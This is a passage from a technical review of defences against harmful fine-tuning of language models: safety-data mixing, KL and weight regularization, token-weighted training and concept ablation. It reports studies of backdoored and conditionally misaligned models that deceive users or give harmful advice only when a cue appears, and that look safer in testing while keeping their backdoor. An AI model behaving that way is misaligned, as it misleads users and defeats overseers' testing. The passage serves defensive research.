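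Four papers offer evidence on this. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the safety set at 100 examples and the customer's dataset at 1,000, then raised the harmful share of that dataset from 5 to 25 per cent. The number of safety examples per harmful example therefore fell from 2 to 0.4. *Safety Anchor* (2026), *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) and Hu, Shen and colleagues also measured how well Lisa or SafeInstr held up as the harmful share rose. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers at the lowest and highest harmful shares.

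| Source | Model | Harmful share | No defence | SafeInstr | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 5% to 25% | 34.9 to 53.8 | 3.1 to 37.5 | 13.1 to 44.5 |
| Hu, Shen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5% to 20% | 21.9 to 61.7 | not tested | 14.5 to 39.1 |
| *Safety Anchor* | Qwen2.5-7B | 5% to 30% | 66.5 to 70.5 | not tested | 26.3 to 45.0 |
| *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* | Llama-2-7B | 5% to 50% | 72.7 to 82.0 | 26.8 to 62.2 | 61.1 to 72.2 |

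The levels differ so much between papers that only the trend within each row is informative. In every row, unsafe answers became more common under each method tested as the harmful share rose, but they stayed less common than with no defence. SafeInstr's advantage over no defence fell by about half in the two papers that tested it. Lisa's advantage also shrank in three of the papers, but in the experiment by Hu, Shen and colleagues it grew from 7.4 to 22.6 percentage points because the undefended model got worse even faster.

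When much of the fine-tuning data is harmful, adding a lot of safety data does not reliably protect the model. In *GR-SAP* (2026), which used ordinary mathematics as the customer's tasks, a safety-data ratio of 0.1 worked best, and raising it towards 0.3 often made the model less safe. On one benchmark, Llama 3's harmful score rose from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent. *DataRx* (2026) reports that safer models generally also refused more harmless requests, and that the quality of the safety data mattered. When the safety data came from the public collection BeaverTails, models became less safe as its proportion grew. A small number of examples from Aegis, another public collection, helped considerably, though adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain.

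Yi and colleagues found a way to make the same 100 examples more effective. They compared the gradients of the customer's loss and the safety loss using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. With clean customer data the similarity was 0.02, so the two tasks barely interfered. It fell to −0.05 with 25 per cent harmful data and to −0.16 when all the data were harmful, which means that updates that improved the model's fit to the customer's data also made it less safe.

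Their method, SafeGrad, checks for this at every step. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient:

$$g'_{\text{customer}} = g_{\text{customer}} - \frac{g_{\text{customer}} \cdot g_{\text{safety}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safety}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safety}}$$

If the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the customer's is $(-2, 3)$, SafeGrad removes the conflicting $-2$ from the customer's gradient, leaving $(0, 3)$. It then adds the safety gradient and updates the weights. The model still learns whatever lies along the second axis.

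SafeGrad kept unsafe answers between 3.3 and 4.4 per cent at every share of harmful data from 5 to 25 per cent. Part of this result came from using a KL penalty on the safety prompts instead of the ordinary safety loss. With the ordinary loss and 20 per cent harmful data, SafeGrad left 11.7 per cent of answers unsafe, compared with 43.3 per cent for Lisa. The objection therefore applies to mixing that only adds the losses together, but much less to mixing that also handles the conflict between them.

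But all these experiments measured refusals, where the bad examples and the safety examples give opposite answers to similar requests. SafeGrad, like the scheduler, may do little about a bad lesson that does not conflict with the safety examples.

### Choosing safety examples by a loss gap

Emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions, so it is not obvious that mixing refusals into the training data would prevent it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ordinary examples that would counter it. They started with harmless requests and helpful answers from a public dataset, WildGuardMix, and scored each example by how much worse misaligned models predicted the answer than an aligned model did.

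To get the score, they deliberately trained several misaligned models. For an example $d$, let $\ell_{\text{aligned}}(d)$ be the aligned model's average loss per token of the answer, and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{mis}}(d)$ the average of the same loss over the misaligned models. The score is

$$s(d) = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \ell_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\ell_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

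Suppose the aligned model has a loss of 0.5 on an answer, three misaligned models have losses of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The score is $(1.2 - 0.5)/0.6$, or about 1.17. If the loss on another answer is 2.0 for the aligned model and 2.3 for the misaligned models, the score is $0.3/2.1$, or about 0.14, because misalignment makes little difference to how well a model predicts that answer.

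The small constant $\varepsilon$ matters for short answers, which an aligned model sometimes predicts almost perfectly by chance. An answer with losses of 0.02 and 0.06 would score 2.0 without the constant, enough to outrank both of the other examples, but scores 0.33 with it.

Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which misaligned models predict poorly. Training on these made answers to general questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues removed any example with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start of the answer. They then took the highest-scoring examples that remained and added enough of them to equal 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

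They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using 5,400 examples of subtly bad legal advice. The model gave misaligned answers to 25.3 per cent of general questions without a defence and 0.8 per cent with the selected examples. But on legal questions held out from the bad dataset, bad answers hardly declined, from 22.7 to 21.7 per cent. The pattern was the same with insecure code and with medical and security advice. Broad misalignment fell to between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent, while the behaviour that the bad examples had taught remained about as common as without the defence.

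Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, since a provider may want to let customers train an odd but fairly harmless narrow behaviour without making the whole model malicious. But answers to the held-out questions show that the bad lesson is still there, so the method falls short for a provider who wants it removed. The method can also be used on unfamiliar data. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained on the dataset under test, and the method still worked on insecure code when the scores came from models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. Each figure comes from a single run.

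### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Those held-out questions were on the same subject as the bad data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues asked in *Conditional misalignment* whether broad misalignment also survives mixing, and whether a small reminder of the bad data can bring it back.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The fish and seafood recipes, which made up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the data, were harmful, and the rest were normal. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

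With 20 per cent harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The sea-related versions got different results:

| Ordinary question | Misaligned | Sea-related version | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner | 1.4% |
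| What to do when bored on a road trip | 0% | The same, on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A provider testing it with only ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong. The problem was less completely hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10 per cent of the recipes were harmful.

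The good and bad examples here were both recipes, so the obvious difference between them was the subject of the dish. The researchers also tried good data that was completely unlike the bad data, mixing insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations. They asked the model the eight questions with and without a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, as a programming task might.

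| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

When 10 per cent of the training data was harmless conversation, the models showed almost no misalignment on the standard tests. With the coding prompt, some misalignment remained even when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code. When the prompt resembled the training data, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to programming.

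The pattern appeared in more than one model family and with more than one trigger. DeepSeek-V3.1 also showed it, both when trained on insecure code and when trained on bad security advice. After training on the security advice, asking the model to explain something "as if I'm a complete beginner" triggered misaligned answers. With the GPT models, other coding contexts also raised the rate of misaligned answers, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

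Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data lowers the loss both by shifting the model's behaviour in all contexts and by associating bad behaviour with features of the bad examples. Good data counteract the general shift but do not necessarily weaken the association. In the earlier work that discovered emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 65 per cent of the time when prompts evoked coding, compared with 20 per cent when they did not. So some dependence on the prompt arises without mixing, although mixing can make it much stronger.

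The researchers say that mixing in safety data often eliminates misalignment on ordinary prompts and also lowers the rate on prompts that contain a cue. A model that misbehaves only when a question resembles its bad training data will do less harm than one that misbehaves everywhere, unless it is used in exactly that setting, as a model that a company fine-tunes on code probably would be.

Inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompts an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code looked aligned by default but gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one asking for honesty. In another experiment, training on answers written by GPT-4.1 lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the exact training instruction from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent.

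### Good training afterwards

A provider that discovers the problem late can train the model again on good data. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained entirely on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. After 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

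The remaining misalignment is small, and the later training clearly did more than hide the problem, but it did not remove it completely. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, and DeepSeek-V3.1 remained misaligned under the coding prompt after about 43,000 good conversations.

Other work is more encouraging about training on good data afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments that crossed twelve kinds of bad data with twelve kinds of good data on Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Broad misalignment was low after training on most kinds of good data, whether or not they were related to the bad data. But GPT-4o's misalignment on standard questions was also low after mixing, and a low score on broad questions does not rule out misalignment that appears only with a cue.

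Measurements inside a model can help show whether a bad lesson has been removed or hidden. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified internal features that cause the misbehaviour, including one the researchers named the "toxic persona". When they retrained a model that had learned insecure code on good data, these features became less active. If the good data were about health instead of code, however, the toxic persona feature did not fully return to its original level. Good data on the same subject as the bad data may therefore remove more of the lesson, but such data are difficult to choose if nobody knows which data were bad.

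Training a misaligned model on the exact opposite of the data that misaligned it may not restore the original model. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternately misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 on a set of paired answers, swapping which answer in each pair was preferred. These pairs realigned the model better than the other datasets tested, but they did not reverse the damage. Over several rounds, the model settled into a state that neither kind of training changed much.

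*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) was an earlier sign that safety training can leave a planted behaviour in place. The researchers deliberately gave language models backdoors, then applied standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in testing while keeping the backdoor. In the recipe and code experiments, nobody chose a trigger, but the models picked one up from the difference between good and bad examples.

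Souly and colleagues found signs that continued training on clean data may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. They describe earlier research on whether backdoors persist through safety training as inconclusive.

### What a test has to include

To tell whether safety data has removed a bad lesson or hidden it, a tester has to ask the same question with and without features of the suspect training data, such as its subject, its answer format or the wording around its requests. If the misbehaviour disappears without those features but persists with them, the safety data has hidden it.

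The tester also needs comparison models, because a strange system prompt might cause bad answers by itself. The original model should answer the same prompts, and so should a model fine-tuned only on good data, if one is available. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt, which links the later misalignment to the fine-tuning.

Detecting rare misbehaviour requires many samples. At a rate of 0.41 per cent, a tester needs about 730 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Testers should also report results for each question separately. In the experiments with insecure code, average misalignment rose steadily with the amount of bad code, but on some questions it peaked at intermediate mixtures and then declined.

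The test should also resemble the work the model will do. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training on conversations eliminated misalignment in conversation-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the models acted as agents.

A fine-tuning provider holds the customer's dataset, so it can test the model with standard safety questions adapted to the dataset's formats and subjects, without first identifying the bad examples. This will not find every trigger, since some of the prompts that set off misbehaviour in these experiments shared only a few words with the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think someone who receives the finished model without its data is unlikely to guess the right cues.

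## What does regularization toward a safety-tuned model hold in place?

Mixing in safety data only adds good examples, so it can leave harmful behaviour learned during fine-tuning in place. Regularization penalises changes from the safety-tuned reference model. What it preserves depends on how the provider measures those changes and on which prompts.

### Three measures of drift

A KL penalty compares what the two models would write next. At one position in a text, let $p_0(i)$ be the reference model's probability for token $i$ and $p(i)$ the probability from the model in training. The divergence is

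$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p_0(i)\,\log\frac{p_0(i)}{p(i)}$$

The divergence between the reference model and the model being trained is zero when their probabilities match. If the reference model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a refusal and 0.1 to a compliant opening, and training swaps the two, the divergence rises to about 1.76. With LoRA, the provider does not need a second copy of the model in memory because, as Kaczér and colleagues point out, running the model with its adapter switched off gives the reference probabilities.

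LDIFS, short for "$\ell_2$ distance in feature space", compares activations instead. The penalty is

$$\lambda\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ joins the activations from several layers into one long list, $\theta_0$ is the reference model's weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, introduced it for image models. Kaczér and colleagues adapted it to language models, using every fifth layer.

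L2-SP compares the weights themselves. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, defined it as

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

with "SP" for "starting point". The usual penalty on weights, weight decay, has the same form but pulls every weight towards zero, which can itself draw a model away from what it has learned. Lisa's penalty is a close relative that measures distance from the weights at the last switch between datasets.

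Distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, though it is easy to compute. Mukhoti and colleagues note that two sets of weights can be far apart and still produce similar outputs. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs of house numbers, then measured how well its features still worked for eight other image-recognition tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks fell by 11.1 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.8 with L2-SP and 0.7 with LDIFS, although all three models read house numbers about equally well.

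LDIFS helps models retain knowledge about images, but it had almost no effect when Kaczér and colleagues tried it against emergent misalignment.

### One prediction under a KL penalty

The effect of a KL penalty on a single prediction has an exact formula. Suppose a training example teaches one particular token, so that $y(i)$ is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. The loss at that position is

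$$-\sum_i y(i)\log p(i) + \lambda \sum_i p_0(i)\log\frac{p_0(i)}{p(i)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Only part of this expression changes as the model learns:

$$-\sum_i \big(y(i) + \lambda p_0(i)\big)\log p(i)$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy, scaled by $1+\lambda$, with a blend of the taught answer and the reference model's prediction as its target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so training moves the model towards

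$$p(i) = \frac{y(i) + \lambda p_0(i)}{1 + \lambda}$$

*KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that adding the penalty is equivalent to changing the training target. It used the penalty to keep a small set of new recordings from changing a speech recogniser too much.

The table gives the taught token's final probability for several strengths of penalty.

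| Reference model's probability for the taught token | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The penalty hardly matters when the safety-tuned model would probably have written the taught token anyway. It has the most effect on tokens that the safety-tuned model would rarely have chosen, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ even these end up with a probability above 0.9. At any $\lambda$ below 1, the taught token's probability stays above 0.5, so a model that always writes its most likely token will write it. To keep the probability of a rarely chosen token below 0.1, the provider needs a $\lambda$ of more than 9.

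The penalty limits how much probability the fine-tuned model can give to anything new. It restrains a customer's product name and the opening of a harmful answer equally if the reference model gives them the same probability.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough and the model could adjust each prediction separately. In a real run, all the predictions share the same weights, and training usually stops earlier. The penalty also has no effect on the first update, because its gradient is zero while the two models are identical.

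Some programs swap the two distributions inside the divergence, which changes the result. With the swap and a reference probability of 0.1, the taught token's probability ends at about 0.48 when $\lambda$ is 1, but above 0.999 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. A value of $\lambda$ that works in one program may be far too weak in another.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

If a prompt appears only in the penalty's data, the loss on it is just the KL term, which is lowest when the model matches the safety-tuned model ($p = p_0$), however small $\lambda$ is. In principle, a penalty on separate prompts could therefore fully preserve the model's behaviour on those prompts without restricting what it learns from the customer's data. In practice, the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a strong training signal from the customer's data can still change that behaviour if the penalty is weak.

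Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the customer's own data, with $\lambda = 0.1$. A provider can do this without collecting any other data, but the penalty then acts on the same words the customer is trying to teach the model. In their experiments, the penalty weakened the narrow bad behaviour as well as the broad misalignment, and it stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols.

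Any protection on prompts outside the fine-tuning data has to carry over through the shared weights. In the image experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues applied LDIFS only to satellite photographs, yet the activations also stayed close to the original model's on everyday objects and traffic signs. But in a fine-tuning attack the attacker chooses the data, so a provider cannot count on it to represent the situations the provider wants to protect.

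Yi and colleagues calculated the KL penalty on their own small set of harmful prompts instead. This gives the model being trained more information than a single written refusal would, because it includes the reference model's probabilities for every alternative. With ten safety examples and a customer dataset that was 10 per cent harmful, their method left 4.6 per cent of answers unsafe. The same method with an ordinary loss on ten written refusals left 31.5 per cent unsafe, and needed at least 100 refusals to reach comparable safety.

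These prompts protect refusals. To prevent emergent misalignment this way, a provider would probably have to include ordinary questions in the penalty's data too.

### Holding a bad lesson narrow

A KL penalty toward the original model can keep bad behaviour learned in one area from becoming broad misalignment, which ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce. Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Soligo and Turner's team trained with this penalty was misaligned only in the narrow sense.

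Soligo and colleagues' explanation, as Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, is that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment because it requires a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution.

In the same work, Kaczér and colleagues report that misalignment spread after minimal further training without the penalty. The penalty had kept the model from reaching the broadly misaligned solution, but the model remained close enough to reach it quickly. A provider would therefore need to keep the penalty in any later fine-tuning of the same model.

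Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow solutions are hard to reach. They varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset to try to steer training towards a different solution. No strong run stayed better aligned on broad questions while fitting the training data equally well. A schedule that achieves this may still exist, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason narrow data generalise so broadly as still contested.

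If Soligo and colleagues are right that the broad solution needs a smaller weight change than the narrow one, penalising distance from the starting weights could make emergent misalignment worse. Suppose both solutions fit the bad data equally well, but the broad one lies at distance 3 from the starting weights and the narrow one at distance 5. The L2-SP penalty is then $4.5\alpha$ for the broad solution and $12.5\alpha$ for the narrow one, so it favours the broad one. For emergent misalignment this is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but Feng and colleagues found that penalties on the weights can strengthen the transfer of hidden traits.

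### Restraining some tokens more than others

A selective method tries to hold back the harmful parts of the data and let the rest through. Constrained SFT, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2024, restrains some positions in the answer more than others. As An and colleagues describe it, the program multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by

$$2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log\frac{p}{p_0}\right)$$

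where $p$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give the taught token. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, $p$ equals $p_0$ and the multiplier is 1. If the model's probability for a token has risen from 0.01 to 0.1, the multiplier is 0.89 when $\beta_t$ is 0.1, but only 0.02 when $\beta_t$ is 2. The provider sets $\beta_t$ high for the first few tokens, where a refusal would normally begin, and lower afterwards.

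An and colleagues' Dual-Reference SFT uses two frozen models, the safety-tuned model and a copy that the provider has fine-tuned on toxic data. If the copy assigns a token a much higher probability than the safety-tuned model does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer. This comparison doesn't depend on the token's position.

Let $p_+$ be the safety-tuned model's probability for the taught token and $p_-$ the misaligned copy's. The program computes a control value

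$$\eta = 1 - 4\min\!\left(\frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-},\ \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

which runs from $-1$ for a token that looks safe to $1$ for one that looks harmful. The full loss also contains a constant $\beta$ that pulls the model towards or away from the two references. An and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes that pull very weak. What remains is close to the ordinary gradient multiplied by

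$$\frac{1-\eta}{2} = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2p_+}{p_+ + p_-}\right)$$

If both models give a token a probability of 0.4, its multiplier is 1 and the model learns it normally. The multiplier falls to 0.05 if the safety-tuned model gives the token a probability of 0.02 and the misaligned copy gives it 0.78. At this setting the method works much like a filter that down-weights individual tokens. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold lowered unsafe answers on one test only from 14.3 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 38.5 to 36.5 per cent.

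An and colleagues compared the methods on three models, first with openly harmful training data and then with harmful text inside otherwise useful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

| Training data | Model | No defence | Constrained SFT | Dual-Reference SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | Llama-2-7B | 87.8 | 25.2 | 2.1 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 91.5 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
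| | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1 | 21.5 | 1.8 |
| Harm within mathematics data | Llama-2-7B | 42.2 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 91.5 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| Harm within dialogue summaries | Llama-2-7B | 77.2 | 74.7 | 48.7 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 90.0 | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 74.1 | 40.9 |

Dual-Reference SFT did better than Constrained SFT in every row, and it almost eliminated the damage from openly harmful data. It was much less reliable when a single example contained both harmful and useful text. Only Llama-2 with mathematics data stayed nearly as safe, and Gemma with dialogue summaries still complied with three-quarters of the harmful requests. Judging each token separately helps with mixed examples but does not solve the problem.

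The method also depends on what the misaligned copy has learned. An and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between the copy and the safety-tuned model may be too weak if an attacker uses a kind of harm that was missing from the copy's training data. For example, a copy trained on toxic answers might not differ from the safety-tuned model on flattery or a preference for some product. Where the two models don't differ, every multiplier is 1 and, because $\beta$ is so small, the method becomes almost ordinary fine-tuning.

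Antibody, the example-weighting method of Nguyen and colleagues, also prepares the model before any customer data arrive. It adds a stage of safety training that shrinks the gradients from harmful examples, so those examples have less effect when fine-tuning starts.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

Gradient surgery, the projection step in Yi and colleagues' SafeGrad, acts on the whole update. Let $\rho$ be the weight on the safety gradient that SafeGrad adds afterwards. For a small step of size $\epsilon$ along the combined gradient, the safety loss changes by approximately

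$$-\epsilon\left(g_{\text{safety}} \cdot g'_{\text{customer}} + \rho\,\lVert g_{\text{safety}} \rVert^2\right)$$

After surgery, the first term inside the brackets is zero or positive, so the step should not raise the safety loss. With an ordinary weighted sum, a large enough customer gradient can outweigh the safety gradient and raise that loss.

This assurance is only approximate, because each step has a finite size and the program estimates the safety gradient from a small batch. Yi and colleagues also trained with the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the final update may not be exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient.

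SafeGrad nevertheless worked on models other than Gemma. On average across fine-tuning sets with 5 to 25 per cent harmful data, it reduced unsafe answers from 53.1 to 2.9 per cent on Llama-3-8B and from 45.5 to 5.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on the customer's task fell by less than half a percentage point on both. But the method needed almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, partly because of the reference model, and about twice as much when it used written refusals instead of the KL penalty.

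### Faults that the penalty preserves

A penalty toward a reference model also preserves that model's faults and makes them harder to correct. Suppose that in some situation the safety-tuned model gives a bad token a probability of 0.95 and the good one 0.05. If the customer fine-tunes on data with the good token, the formula for a single prediction raises its probability to only 0.525 at $\lambda = 1$, leaving the bad token at 0.475.

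The same problem can arise when a customer fine-tunes a model more than once. If the provider uses the model from the last job as the new reference, the penalty helps preserve any damage from that job. Keeping the original safety-tuned model as the reference avoids this, but the penalty then also tends to reverse useful changes from earlier jobs.

A penalty also doesn't directly constrain the model's behaviour on kinds of prompts missing from its data. A backdoored model can match the reference exactly on every prompt without the trigger, so the penalty is zero if the data contains no prompts with the trigger.

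Applying these defences to training examples that contain a backdoor trigger gives only partial protection. An and colleagues tested this in another experiment, where the training data planted a backdoor and so included the trigger. Without the trigger, Gemma complied with fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmful requests, even with no defence. When the trigger was present, it complied with 91.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 80.8 per cent after Constrained SFT and 19.6 per cent after Dual-Reference SFT. On a second harmful dataset, it still complied with 38.5 per cent after Dual-Reference SFT.

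## What remains after a concept is ablated from a model's activations?

Concept ablation targets a single concept and, unlike a KL penalty, leaves the model free to change in other ways. It can prevent the model from learning an unwanted behaviour during a short fine-tuning run. But it removes only the representation of the concept that the defender found, at the layer where they found it, and continued training can rebuild the concept elsewhere.

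### Finding a concept direction

The simplest concept direction is the difference between the mean activations of examples with the concept and examples without it. Zhang and colleagues found DataShield's compliance direction this way.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is $(4, 5)$ on harmful prompts and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

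Another direction comes from the weights of a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's values to predict whether the concept is present. This direction usually differs from the difference of means because training optimises the weights to separate activations with the concept from those without it.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled groups. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation from a few features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Researchers then have to work out which features matter. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched for the features behind emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice and noted which features became more or less active. They then added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations to see if it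 caused misaligned answers. They also subtracted it from the misaligned model's activations to see if it reduced such answers. They kept 20 features that passed both tests.

### What linear erasure guarantees

As before, ablation replaces an activation $z$ with $z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$. If $z = (2, 6)$, then $z \cdot v = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6$, and $z' = (2, 6) - (3.6, 4.8) = (-1.6, 1.2)$, which has no component along $v$. Ablation also moves both group averages, $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$, to $(0.16, -0.12)$.

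*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the groups defined by a concept have the same average activation, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for cross-entropy and every other convex loss. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activation, so equal average activations give every group the same average output. With a convex loss, always giving that average output does at least as well as giving outputs that vary around it. Conversely, if the average activations differ, some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

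Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an older method with the same goal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes it as training a linear classifier to predict the concept, projecting out the direction the classifier uses, and repeating until linear classifiers can no longer predict the concept.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, does the job in one calculation:

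$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W (z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept that is either present or absent. Projecting out the difference of means gives the same guarantee, but LEACE achieves it with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

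That small change matters most when the rest of the network stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues prove that all methods that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions when a linear classifier is retrained on the erased activations without regularization. They also warn that erasure removes useful information along with the concept. Removing gender from the representation of a CV, for example, can make it harder to predict the applicant's profession, because some professions are strongly associated with gender. A fine-tuning customer could lose accuracy in the same way if their task is correlated with the ablated concept.

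The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. It applies only to the layer and activations used in the calculation, and every weight update changes those activations.

### Adding the direction instead

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to steer how a fine-tuned model generalises to inputs unlike its training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu group it with methods that use sparse autoencoder features to control what the model represents during training. The ablation is the same for every input.

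Preventive steering, which comes from *Persona Vectors*, adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning instead of removing it. Kaczér and colleagues describe its aim as preventing gradient updates in that direction. Suppose fitting the fine-tuning data requires a value of 5 along a "malice" direction and the model produces 1. If the defender adds 4, the weights don't need to change to reach 5, and the value returns to 1 when the defender stops adding. Ablation holds the value at zero, so training can still reduce the loss by changing the weights to supply the missing signal by another route.

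Subtracting the unwanted direction would widen the gap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the subtraction pushed the value along that direction below zero, which gave training something to compensate for. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and a single run per condition.

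Neither ablation nor preventive steering necessarily changes how the rest of the network uses the concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, an output $w \cdot z + b$ calculated from fixed activations $z$. Steering adds the same amount to every output, and training can offset this by changing $b$, so the best $w$ stays the same. Under ablation, the part of $w$ along the concept direction $v$ receives no gradient and keeps its starting value. If the model already used the concept before fine-tuning, it will use it again once the defender removes the ablation. A language model has many layers, and fine-tuning changes its activations too, so this case shows that the defences can fail in this way but not that they usually do.

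### An experiment with birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues studied what happens to a concept in this situation using Waterbirds, a task in which a model classifies images of birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In their 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so a model could get every answer right by looking only at the background. Filtering out examples could not have corrected this, because no image showed a bird against the other background.

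They trained DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and tested it on 256 new birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6 per cent.

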